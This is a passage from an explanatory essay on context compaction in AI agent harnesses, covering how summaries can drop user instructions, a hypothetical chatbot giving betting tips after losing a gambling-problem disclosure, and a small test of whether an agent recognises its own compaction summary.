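When a long session fills the context window, many harnesses have a model summarise the conversation, then continue with the summary in its place. This is called compaction. Claude Code then rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk, so those instructions return word for word. Anthropic warns that an instruction given only in the conversation may be lost. If the designer tells her agent in the chat to send no invoices until she has checked the hours, the summary might leave that condition out, but if she wrote it in CLAUDE.md, it would return to the context window after every compaction.

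Losing a qualification like this could do harm. Waites (2026), in *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*, imagines somebody who tells a chatbot that they have a gambling problem and then talks about sport for four hours. Summaries of the conversation retain the talk about sport but not the gambling problem, and the chatbot later gives the person betting tips. Waites suspects that similar failures caused some of the bad chatbot advice reported in the news. He proposes pinning important text, so that the harness copies it unchanged into the context window after each summary.

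Waites also gives a first-hand account of an agent that had been through compaction. It too is a single case, and much shorter than Kellogg's, because he set his system to summarise after one message to test it. When he asked the agent whether it had experienced compaction, it explained correctly what compaction is and said that it hadn't happened yet. It could describe the summary in its context window, but insisted that this was a briefing the system had given it at the start of the conversation.

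Waites then added one line to the agent's input, a count of how many times compaction had happened. With the same model and prompts, the agent now answered that compaction had happened once. This is close to a controlled experiment, although he reports only one conversation with the count and one without.

The agent's first answer was understandable, since a summary of a conversation and a briefing written in advance can look identical. But the difference affects how far the agent should trust the text. Someone working from memory usually knows that they may have forgotten something, whereas an agent that takes the summary for a complete briefing has no reason to suspect that a condition is missing or to ask the user about it.
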